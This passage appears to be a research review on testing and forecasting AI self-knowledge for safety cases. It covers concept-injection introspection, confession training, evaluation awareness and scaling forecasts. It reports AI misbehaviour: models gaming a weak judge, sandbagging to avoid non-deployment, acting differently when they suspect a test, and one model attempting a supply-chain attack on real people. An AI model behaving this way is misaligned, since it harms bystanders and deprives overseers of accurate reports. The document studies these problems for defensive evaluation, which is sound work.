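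### Telling an injection from a suggestive prompt

Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access because the prompt contains no clues about the injection. Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's test had only ordinary trials and injection trials. "Someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model can pass by noticing only that its state is unusual.

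In an added condition called "gaslight", the experimenter leaves the activations alone but writes in the prompt that the model is obsessed with some concept. The model's state should then be unusual, although nobody has injected anything.

When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only "injected thought" or "no injection", they passed the ordinary test, with very few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they often answered "injected thought" on the gaslight trials too. This mistake is not very damaging, since they had no way to report that the text was responsible.

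When Singh and colleagues added that option, the models still failed. Llama's answers were close to chance and leaned towards injection, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B, which largely reproduced Lindsey's result on the ordinary test, also failed this one.

Despite this, a fair amount of Lindsey's result still holds. A model that reports injections more often than it gives false alarms is responding to something inside it, unless the injection just makes it more likely to say "yes". It may not know that the change came from tampering, but Singh and colleagues point out that a real monitor could also represent a state's content without representing its source.

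The three-way failures also have limits. Singh and colleagues used only two wordings of each task. Qwen-32B's scores ranged across 24 prompts, which suggests that a third wording might have produced better results. They also couldn't test Claude. Some newer Claude model might be able to tell an injection from a suggestive prompt, but nobody has shown that one can.

### "Apple"

We can also learn what a model detects from its wrong guesses. A model with partial access to an injected concept should make near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald looked for near misses by Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts.

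Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". That word seems to be Qwen's default, since the model gives it a 97% probability when simply told to name a word. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with no apparent relation to the injected concept.

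Lederman and Mahowald then showed that they could change naming much more than detection. First, they replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the injected concept, for example "Bread." This raised naming more than detection at every layer in both models. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Without an injection, the odd opening word caused no false alarms, so the models weren't just reacting to strange text.

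Next, they stopped the injection at the end of the question instead of continuing it through Qwen's reply. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in a later layer. The timing of its guesses also fit this result, since wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into the reply and right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

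Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then find a name for it by other means. Injecting the concept "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread", so it will sometimes produce the right word without recognising the concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare this process to a well-known theory of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation.

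In Lindsey's comparison of Claude models, a model had to name the injected concept correctly to score. A newer model could therefore score higher because injections steer its writing more effectively without making it incoherent, even if it detects no more of them than its predecessor.

Detection depends at least partly on the concept, since Gemma-3-27B detected every injection of "garlic" and none of "silk". Qwen-32B could often pick an injected concept from a list after the injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection's effects can persist and influence a choice without the model recognising them as such.

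Their results may also help explain why an earlier attempt to repeat Lindsey's test on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Llama named the right concept in 12.9% of coherent replies when the concept was injected at layer 30, but in only 0.7% at layer 80. The earlier attempt included layer 84, so it may have concentrated on layers that were too late.

### Questions about another model, and trained denials

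Lederman and Mahowald also asked whether *another* model had received an injection, when the answer should have been "no". At many layers, an injection made Qwen say "yes" to this about as often as to the question about itself. Its reports of detection at those layers may only reflect that the injection makes it more likely to say "yes" to any question about injected thoughts.

At a few layers, the model said "yes" more often about itself. But even with one of the better settings, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often to the question about itself than to either of these, so some detection seems to remain after allowing for the general push toward "yes", but readers would have to discount its answers heavily.

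Trained denials can distort the results in the other direction. When Qwen and Llama coherently denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in their middle layers, as read with a logit lens, were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. On simple questions whose answer is "no", an injection lowered those odds, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the increase.

Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, published Shiller's replication in December 2026. The replication examines both kinds of distortion together. If a developer trains one model to deny having mental states but lets its successor talk about them, the successor could look more introspective even if it has no better access to its own activations.

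Shiller doesn't think the matter is settled, but his scepticism depends on his starting assumption that we shouldn't take it for granted that current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who thinks this is fairly likely could accept all the same results and be less sceptical.

### Controls for a claim of a new ability

Anyone who claims that self-knowledge arrived with a particular model should first compare the model's predictions about itself with those of an outside predictor. The outside predictor needs the same information and should be at least as capable, or the model may do better just because it is better at prediction. No outside predictor is more capable than the strongest model available, so for that model evaluators could use a rival model of the same generation, the average behaviour of other models, and a nearly identical model if the developer can supply one.

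Researchers should compare both the old and the new model with an outsider, because the claim is that the model's advantage over the outsider has grown. If all four accuracies are near 50% and independent, a study needs roughly 3,100 questions per score for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point increase in that advantage. Using the same questions for the model and the outsider should reduce that number. Blandfort and Pawar's wide interval shows how easily a study with fewer conditions can miss a modest change.

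Asking the model the same question about another model takes much less work. In a concept-injection test, evaluators inject a concept into the model and ask it whether a different model has received one. They then subtract the rate of "yes" answers from the rate when the model is asked about itself. The two questions should be about equally likely to get a "yes" before the injection, because *Introspection or entropy?* found that how far the injection shifts the answer depends on how sure the model already was. For tests of behaviour, evaluators can ask the model about AI agents in general and then check which model's behaviour the answers fit best.

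Evaluators need to compare the model with an input-only classifier whenever the internal state could be predictable from the prompt. The classifier should get as many labelled examples as the model and no activations beyond the raw representations of the words. If it performs as well as the model, the evaluator needs new items whose words don't predict the label. In concept injection, the classifier should also get the part of the model's reply that comes before the model names the concept, because the injection may already have changed that wording.

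The last control is a prompt change matched to the injection. Evaluators could adjust the prompt's text until it makes the model bring up the concept in unrelated writing about as often as the injection does. They could then mix injection trials, text trials and ordinary trials, and let the model answer "injection", "text" or "neither", with the options in shuffled order. A successor that has only become more alert to oddities would be better at separating both kinds of tampering from ordinary trials, but it still couldn't tell an injection from a suggestive prompt.

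## What a safety case needs from a model's self-knowledge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A model's self-knowledge can matter to that argument in two opposite ways. An inability argument is that the model is safe because it lacks knowledge a harmful plan would need, such as how its developers monitor it. The dangerous error here is to miss an ability the model has. A reliance argument depends on the model's reports about itself, such as a report that it followed its instructions, and the dangerous error is to credit the model with an ability it lacks.

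Which test result matters depends on what the safety case relies on. Qwen-32B's accuracy at detecting tampering ranged from about 42% to 84% across 24 prompts. A safety case that relies on the model's reports has to allow for accuracy as low as 42%, unless the developer controls the prompt. If the case relies on the model being unable to detect tampering, the 84% is the relevant figure, because the model could be given a helpful prompt in use.

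### Arguing that a model can't

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Situational awareness here means being able to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment, and stealth means being able to get around oversight. They introduced tests of both, which Google has since used on its new models.

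Situational awareness overlaps with self-knowledge but is broader. In a test called Max Tokens, a setting severely limits how much the agent can write at a time, but the task needs a longer output. The agent has to notice its own limitation and change the setting. It could fail because it didn't notice the limitation or because it didn't know what to do about it.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 situational-awareness tests and 1 of the 4 stealth tests, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It had 50 attempts and a set-up that let it reason and reflect. It did notably better than the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the situational-awareness tests, but it did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many of its scores were lower.

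These failures mattered to the company's wider conclusion. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was substantially prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. If the model had those abilities and the tests missed them, that judgment would lose its basis.

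Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational-awareness tests, including Max Tokens, that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model's results on the other situational-awareness tests as inconsistent and its stealth as similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. The model therefore stayed below the level at which the company would investigate further.

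The new results came from Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for reasoning, so some of the gain may come from better elicitation. Elicitation probably doesn't explain all of it, since Google had also tested Gemini 2.5 in Deep Think mode. Either way, anyone who had cited the three earlier failures as evidence of what Gemini models can't do would have had to withdraw that claim.

An inability argument can still hold if one of its parts fails, because the harmful plan requires every ability on the list. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed situational awareness and a 10% chance that they missed stealth. If those errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that the model has both abilities. But a poor agent set-up or deliberate underperformance could hide both, in which case the chance could be as high as 10%.

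The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds at some step of a plan 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all 50 test attempts. In a thousand attempts during real use, it would succeed about ten times. Anyone arguing that a model is unable to carry out a plan therefore has to state how many chances the model will get and whether anyone would notice the failures.

Google DeepMind scored its cyber tests with this kind of caution. It counted a challenge as solved if any of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded, and its count included two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro had solved by unintended shortcuts. The same scoring would be reckless in a reliance argument, because a model that reported a problem in only one of 200 attempts would pass.

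### Models that suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It is therefore hard to argue that the model has no concept of being tested. But the figure doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would score just as high. To judge that, evaluators would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work.

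A model may also suspect it is being tested and behave no differently. Anthropic used interpretability tools on transcripts from its own audits to look for cases where suspicion did change behaviour. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

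*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's Gemini typically acts more safely when it recognises a scenario as a test, though it sometimes misbehaves instead. A model that adjusts its behaviour in tests could also adjust its scores, so a low score on situational awareness is least trustworthy when the model is highly aware of its situation.

Companies have started to rely less on what models cannot do when making their safety cases. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the others concern matters such as how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent harm. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly with scale.

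### Arguing that a model will tell

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report its own misbehaviour. After any answer, the model could be asked for a second output, called a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score never affected the reward for the answer, so the model could earn reward for cheating and further reward for admitting it.

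*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even when a model has cheated on a task, confessing honestly is usually easier than lying about it. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so trying to fool the grader has a higher expected reward. If a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, an honest one has a higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely, because the model only has to point to what it did.

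OpenAI tested this by having a weak judge grade both outputs. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge missed more and more of these failures. But the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

OpenAI reports an average false negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke several kinds of misbehaviour. This means that the model misbehaved and didn't confess in 4.4% of all cases, not that it failed to confess 4.4% of its misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved half the time, it hid or missed about 9% of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved a tenth of the time, it hid or missed 44%. A safety case needs the share of misbehaviour that the model doesn't confess, as well as the rate of false confessions,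 which the 4.4% leaves out.

OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. So the training seems to have improved honesty more than self-knowledge. This is good news about the model's willingness to report its errors, but an error in a power station's control software is just as dangerous when the model fails to notice it as when the model hides it.

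Barak and colleagues looked more closely at what training had changed, using a newer and somewhat better training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model already mostly reported this correctly. When the model had behaved badly, training made it significantly more likely to say that it had broken an objective, whereas before training it more often said it was unsure. The improvement varied a lot between tests.

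Nobody has yet shown that confessions involve privileged access. A model writing a confession can draw on the internal computations behind its answer, which an outside reader can't see, as well as the text. But a different model reading the same transcript might spot the misbehaviour just as well. Barak and colleagues propose comparing confessions about a model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's, but say they haven't done this.

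A safety case can do without privileged access as long as the confessions catch something other safeguards miss. Early evidence on this is mixed. Barak and colleagues gave an automated monitor the model's confession, its written reasoning, or both. The monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning in many cases, and better in some. Many of those tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, so they may have been a poor match for a method that asks the model whether it broke instructions. The fixed format is also a limitation, because a model may answer every question honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

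### What one report is worth

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of some hidden problem, such as tampering with its internal processing. It reports the problem 20% of the time when the problem is present, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without the problem. These results are close to Claude Opus 4.1's on concept injection. The rule from the section on failed tests gives an upper bound of about 3% for the false alarm rate, so a cautious developer would use 3%.

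Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 have the problem and 900 don't. The model says "yes" in 20 of the 100 and in 27 of the 900. It says "no" in the other 953, of which 80 have the problem. The second row below shows a model that detects 95% of problems with the same false alarm rate:

| Detection rate | "Yes" with the problem | "Yes" without it | Chance of the problem after "yes" | Chance of the problem after "no" |
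| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20 | 27 | 43% | 8% |
| 95% | 95 | 27 | 78% | 0.6% |

A "yes" from the weaker model raises the chance of a problem from 10% to 43%, which would justify an investigation. A "no" only lowers it to 8%, so a developer could use this model as an extra alarm, but not to clear a system for use.

A lower false alarm rate makes only a "yes" more reliable. If the false alarm rate is really 0.3%, a "yes" from the weaker model raises the chance of a problem to 88%, while a "no" still leaves it at 8%. Much of the published research has worked to rule out false alarms, which is the right priority for showing that introspection exists. But for an argument that relies on a "no", the detection rate matters far more.

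Asking the weaker model repeatedly could help, but its answers are unlikely to be independent. Even if they were, it would take 16 "no" answers to match one from the stronger model, and a model with no problem would have about a 39% chance of giving at least one false alarm in 16 answers.

If only one case in 1,000 has the problem, the weaker model gives about 150 false alarms for every correct one, so its "yes" raises the chance that the problem is present to only 0.7%. The stronger model's "yes" raises it to about 3%. A developer therefore has to state how common they think the problem is before anyone can judge how likely a report is to be correct.

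Developers also have to show that the detection rate is as high as they say. If the trials are independent, the model has to detect the problem in all 59 of 59 cases for them to be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of such cases. Real cases of a hidden problem are rare, and developers don't know where they are, so they would have to plant most of the 59.

### Error rates on the problem that matters

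Planted problems have to resemble the ones the safety case is about. A model that notices the concept "denim" in its activations may not notice that it is pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. Even training a model on one kind of disturbance may not prepare it for another, as with Llama-1B.

The confession experiments are closer to what a developer needs, because they measured whether the model reported things it had actually done. But they used tests built to provoke misbehaviour. A model that has just cheated in an obvious way can easily report it, while the harmful mistakes in ordinary use may be the ones it never detected. A developer could check this by taking failures that users or reviewers found in real work and measuring how many the model reports when asked.

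An inability argument works only if the plan needs the ability that the model failed to show. A model that can't work out how to edit its own settings may still know enough about its monitoring to avoid it. It is safer to test for the simplest knowledge that would be enough for the plan than for more impressive knowledge that would also be enough but isn't necessary.

### The same answer in different words and settings

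A developer who relies on a model's reports can control the wording of the question, but usually not everything else in the conversation, such as the documents a user has uploaded. An added document can sharply lower a model's accuracy, as it did for Llama-3.3-70B.

An average detection rate doesn't show how much detection varies between contexts. Suppose a model detects 95% of problems in half of its contexts and 20% in the other half. Its average is 57.5%, and with the 10% prior and 3% false alarm rate used above, a "no" from the model lowers the chance of a problem to about 5%. A developer who had tested only the good contexts would think the chance was 0.6%. Evaluators should therefore sample contexts from the planned use and report the detection rate in the worst ones as well as the average.

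A model's answers in an interview can also differ from what its actions imply. During a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that the victims trust, on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

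When asked directly, Mythos 5 gave the right answer, but that answer was a poor guide to what it did. Evaluators using only interviews would have credited it with understanding the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, so anyone making a reliance argument has to compare what a model says with what it does in the middle of a task, as well as with the facts.

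### Reports that could cost the model something

Most self-knowledge tests give a model no reason to misreport. The reports that matter most to a safety case may be ones that would lead developers to retrain, restrict or withdraw the model.

One of the confession tests came close to this. It tested for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found an apparent regression on this test after training, but they read the transcripts and judged most of the misses borderline. In these, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the threshold.

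Calling these cases borderline is fair when testing whether the model conceals its actions, but the motive matters more in a safety case. A model that submits a wrong answer by mistake needs more training on the task, but if it does so to avoid a consequence, none of its other low scores can be trusted.

An overall detection rate can easily hide a weakness here. If a model reports 98% of problems when it has no reason to hide them and 20% when it does, and only a tenth of the test cases give it a reason, the overall rate is about 90%. In real use, the model could have a reason to hide nearly all the serious problems, and it would then report only about 20% of those.

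Evaluators can test whether expected consequences change a model's self-reports by giving it the same hidden problem twice. In one version they tell it that the report will have no consequences, and in the other that a "yes" will lead to retraining. If detection falls in the second version, the safety case should use the lower detection rate. A drop would be strong evidence of a problem, but finding no drop would be weaker evidence of safety, because the model may not have believed in the consequences or may have recognised the test.

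Confession training should reduce the incentive to misreport, since it doesn't penalize the model for admitting misbehavior. But if developers act on confessions after training, as they should, a model with enough situational awareness could work out that confessing has consequences. OpenAI's experiments, which it describes as limited in scale, can't settle whether the model would then keep confessing.

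### When a negative finding expires

Google DeepMind uses a "safety buffer" to allow for growth in ability between tests. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level, the level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests won't reach the critical level. It tests at fixed intervals and also when it detects a significant jump in capability.

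Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets out the rules for retesting. The company assesses each new frontier model before its first external deployment. After later rounds of post-training, it checks for material changes, based on information such as the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier justification. It may also test more often, or adjust the alert thresholds, if progress is using up the buffer.

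New post-training should be reason enough to rerun self-knowledge tests, whatever a model's scores on general benchmarks. In the Claude models, success at concept injection tests mostly didn't follow general ability, and a short round of ordinary preference training changed OLMo's results. A mathematics or programming benchmark might not detect such a change.

A better elicitation method should also trigger reassessment, even if the model is unchanged, because it can overturn a negative finding, as it did for Qwen-32B. Google's conditions for reassessment wouldn't cover this case, because they apply to later versions of a model. A negative finding stays at risk longest for models with public weights, since anyone can keep trying new prompts and training methods after the developer has lost interest.

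A negative finding should be reported with the exact model version, its post-training, the elicitation methods used and an expiry date, after which nobody should cite it without a new test. The expiry date is a backstop in case a new method appears and the developer doesn't hear of it. Choosing the date requires a forecast of progress, but the Gemini results suggest it should be months away rather than years. Three tests went from unsolved to almost always solved between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google had built the newer model on the older one.

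Developers also need a replacement for an inability argument that no longer holds. In the April framework, Google DeepMind moved one capability level from "critical" to "tracked", a category for less severe risks. A model reaches this level when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control. Google can still deploy such a model, but has to assess periodically whether the model is inclined to misbehave and whether Google's own defences would hold. If they wouldn't, it has to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), includes assessments against both tracked and critical levels for loss of control, and a separate assessment of the model's alignment.

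Safety arguments that rely on a model's self-knowledge can also go out of date, and this is harder to notice. If new post-training cuts a model's detection rate from 95% to 20%, the developer sees fewer reports of problems, which looks like an improvement. Planting known problems during normal use would reveal the change. With 50 planted cases, a model that still detects 95% should miss two or three, and one that detects 80% should miss about ten. The planted cases have to look like ordinary work, because a model that can recognise them could report only those.

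## How to forecast when self-knowledge becomes reliable

A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks some knowledge has to estimate how soon a successor could have it, and one who wants to base a safety argument on a model's reports has to estimate when they will be accurate enough. No one seems to have scored a published forecast of self-knowledge, so the forecasting methods have to come from research on other abilities.

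### Choosing something that can be forecast

"Models will be able to introspect by 2028" isn't a usable forecast, because no result would settle it. In research that Lindsey reviews, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 did fairly well at predicting their own outputs. But when two rules suited a situation equally well, every model tested was barely better than chance at predicting which one it would follow. The first result would support a forecast that models would "know their own behaviour" by 2024, and the second would count against it.

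A forecast target needs a named ability, a measured error rate, a fixed limit on elicitation, and a date or model generation. For example, a developer might forecast that one of its models released by the end of 2027 will detect at least 95% of injections of 200 new concepts, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of 1,000 control trials. The evaluators could try up to 24 prompts and use up to 1,000 training examples. The safety case should determine the error rates, and the forecaster shouldn't adjust them later.

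A forecaster also has to specify what the model gets to see. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models predicted their own behaviour much better when they saw the exact questions than when they saw only a description. It may also help to name an alternative that self-reports have to beat. Blandfort and Pawar's most expensive method was to run each model on newly generated scenarios similar to the real test. The results had an average correlation of only 0.14 with the model's actual behaviour, but the correlation was 0.56 on the tests of blackmail and leaking, so a developer worried about those behaviours might do better to run the model on similar scenarios than to rely on its self-reports.

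### Working through a trend

Suppose the true success rates of three successive generations on some test are 2%, 5% and 12%. The increases look uneven in percentage points, but they are almost equal in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a success rate *p* divided by the failure rate:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Generation | True success rate | Log-odds | Chance of no success in 50 trials |
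| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | −3.89 | 36% |
| 2 | 5% | −2.94 | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | −1.99 | 0.2% |

Each generation adds about 0.95 to the log-odds of success. If that continues, the next five generations will succeed 26%, 48%, 70%, 86% and 94% of the time, so 95% is about five generations away.

If evaluators run 50 trials per model, the first model has a 36% chance of never succeeding and the second an 8% chance. The evaluators could therefore record the ability as "absent, absent, present" even though it was improving steadily. This result is much more likely, at about 47%, if they require at least three successes before they call the ability present.

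Small samples also make the slope very uncertain. Even if the first and third models succeed in 1 and 6 of 50 trials, matching their true rates, the 95% interval for the rise per generation runs from about −0.1 to 2.0, so the evaluators couldn't rule out zero improvement. With 1,000 trials per model, they could narrow the forecast to roughly four to seven more generations.

More trials wouldn't show whether the trend will continue. A rising straight line in log-odds eventually approaches 100% success, but some injections may stay undetectable, as "silk" was for Gemma. A curve that levels off at 60% fits the same three success rates almost as well, with steps of 0.97 and 1.01 on a scale adjusted for that ceiling, and it would mean that no model ever reaches 95%. A forecast based on such low scores should therefore include a substantial chance that the trend levels off before 95%.

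### Separating ability from elicitation

Better elicitation can raise a model's score as much as several generations of progress. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, suppressing refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%. That is a gain of about 2.7 in log-odds, or nearly three generations of progress at 0.95 per generation.

Now suppose the evaluators give the first two models in the example a plain prompt, but find a method that adds 2.7 before they test the third. It scores 67% instead of 12%. A line through the first and third scores then puts 95% just one generation away. If they had tested every model with the better method, the forecast would be two to three generations, and with the plain prompt it would still be about five. So the forecast needs separate terms for ability and elicitation:

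log-odds(success) = *a* + *b*·*g* + *c*·*e*

Here *g* is the generation, and *e* is 0 for a plain test and 1 for a test with the full elicitation budget. The slope *b* is the progress per generation, and *c* is the gain from elicitation. Evaluators can estimate *c* only if they test some models both ways.

The value of *c* may also differ between models. When Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models to locate injections, the average gain was about 2.7 in log-odds for the 1B model, 1.2 for the 3B and 0.7 for the 8B.

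Part of the gain may come from a greater willingness to answer "yes". Gemma's measured false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3% when the researchers suppressed refusals. If the ordinary model's true rate was 1%, its sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 1.1 to 1.8. If the true rate was 0.1%, *d′* was already about 1.85, and a lower threshold for answering "yes" could explain the whole gain. Forecasters should therefore predict sensitivity and false alarms separately, which requires enough control trials to measure a very low false alarm rate.

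*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) is a precedent for forecasting with and without strong elicitation. It gives a low-elicitation forecast for agents that nobody has optimised and a high-elicitation forecast based on the best published scores. It covers three agent benchmarks but has no high-elicitation forecast for one of them, because nobody had published the necessary results. Self-knowledge tests have the same problem, since most models have been tested in only one way.

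### Fine-tuning as an early signal

If a model fails a test but passes after training on examples of the task, the number of examples it needs may indicate how close its successors are to passing without that training. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a forecasting method.

They used saved versions of OpenLLaMA, a series of open models, and four benchmarks, including exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). With only a few examples in the prompt, the 3B model's scores were trivial throughout its training, while the 7B and 13B models eventually did better. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the 3B model on different amounts of data and fitted this formula to the results:

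score = *A* · max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*, where *E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

*L* is the model's pre-training loss, so a lower *L* means a better model. The score stays at a floor *B* until the loss falls below a threshold *E*, then rises at a rate *A*. Increasing *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples, raises the threshold, so weaker models can score above the floor. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. To forecast when models will succeed without fine-tuning, the researchers set *D* to the small number of examples in the prompt.

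The method predicted the threshold accurately on all four benchmarks, but it gave little warning. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute needed to pass, and on the other two it needed about half. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts, which used models with a thousandth of the compute but were for tasks that models could already partly do. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Llama 2 would start to solve a set of hard programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check this.

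Two years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still gives the method's range as four times the compute. A new generation of models can use more than four times the compute of the previous one, so the method may give less than one generation of warning.

The method suits self-knowledge because it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it, as long as the threshold moves predictably with the amount of data. Evaluators can also produce as many training examples as they like for concept injection and self-prediction, because they know the right answers.

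But pre-training loss is a poor guide to an ability that appears during post-training. Gemma's base model and finished assistant share the same pre-training, yet only the assistant could tell injection trials from ordinary ones. A forecaster would need to replace *L* with a measure that changes during post-training, and nobody has shown which measure that should be.

The closest test so far is Hahami and colleagues' training of Llama models. Llama-1B learned to locate injections that the larger models, at their best settings, could already locate without training. Snell and colleagues' method relies on this pattern. However, its formula also requires better models to score higher after the same fine-tuning, and here the average scores fell with size, so a forecaster couldn't fit a sensible threshold to these results. The training set-up may have suited the smallest model best.

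### Forecasting from general ability

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training new models altogether. They collected the benchmark scores of 77 open base models from 21 families and found that three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly general ability, captured nearly 80%. They then predicted performance on harder tasks from these three scores, *S*:

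log-odds(success) = *β* · *S* + *α*

The weights *β* and the constant *α* are the same for every family. Families differ only in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, so a forecaster can combine models from many developers instead of relying on the three to five sizes in one family.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. It predicted several supposedly emergent abilities much better than training compute did, and it predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. In May 2024 they registered their formulas for future models. Four months later, the predictions held up well on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

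Later research has been less encouraging about forecasts of this kind. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks that earlier researchers had used to predict performance from pre-training loss. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. Details such as the number of answer options could also make performance on the same task follow a clean trend in one set-up and rise and fall in another. Ruan and colleagues used benchmark scores rather than loss, so this doesn't refute their work, but a forecaster does have to check each new task. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also describes the record as mixed, though it finds that models with the same loss usually have the same abilities.

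*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test across time. Using thousands of open models, the researchers estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On hard mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so forecasts from older models were too low.

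These tests extended only about three months ahead and covered only levels of compute that the earlier models had already reached. They show that some boundaries are stable over a short time, but not that anyone can predict the performance of much larger models. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Concept injection seems closer to mathematics and instruction following, because base models did no better than chance on it.

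The assumption that *α* is the same for every family also doesn't fit self-knowledge. Two models from different developers can have equal general ability, yet one reports noticing something and the other denies it. Even among the Claude models, success on concept-injection tests mostly didn't follow general ability. A forecaster could give each developer its own *α*, but would have to estimate it from only a few models, and a change in the developer's post-training would make the estimate out of date.

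### Evaluation awareness as a test case

Most published scaling research on an ability related to self-knowledge concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Evaluation awareness is knowledge of the model's circumstances more than of its internal states, but it shows what can happen to a simple scaling law.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used linear probes to measure evaluation awareness in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that it follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of a model's size multiplies awareness by the same factor, and said this would allow forecasts of deceptive behaviour in larger models. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend, because of concerns that Qwen had trained on test data. They also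 had only one or two sizes of some model families, so they could have missed rises and falls within a family.

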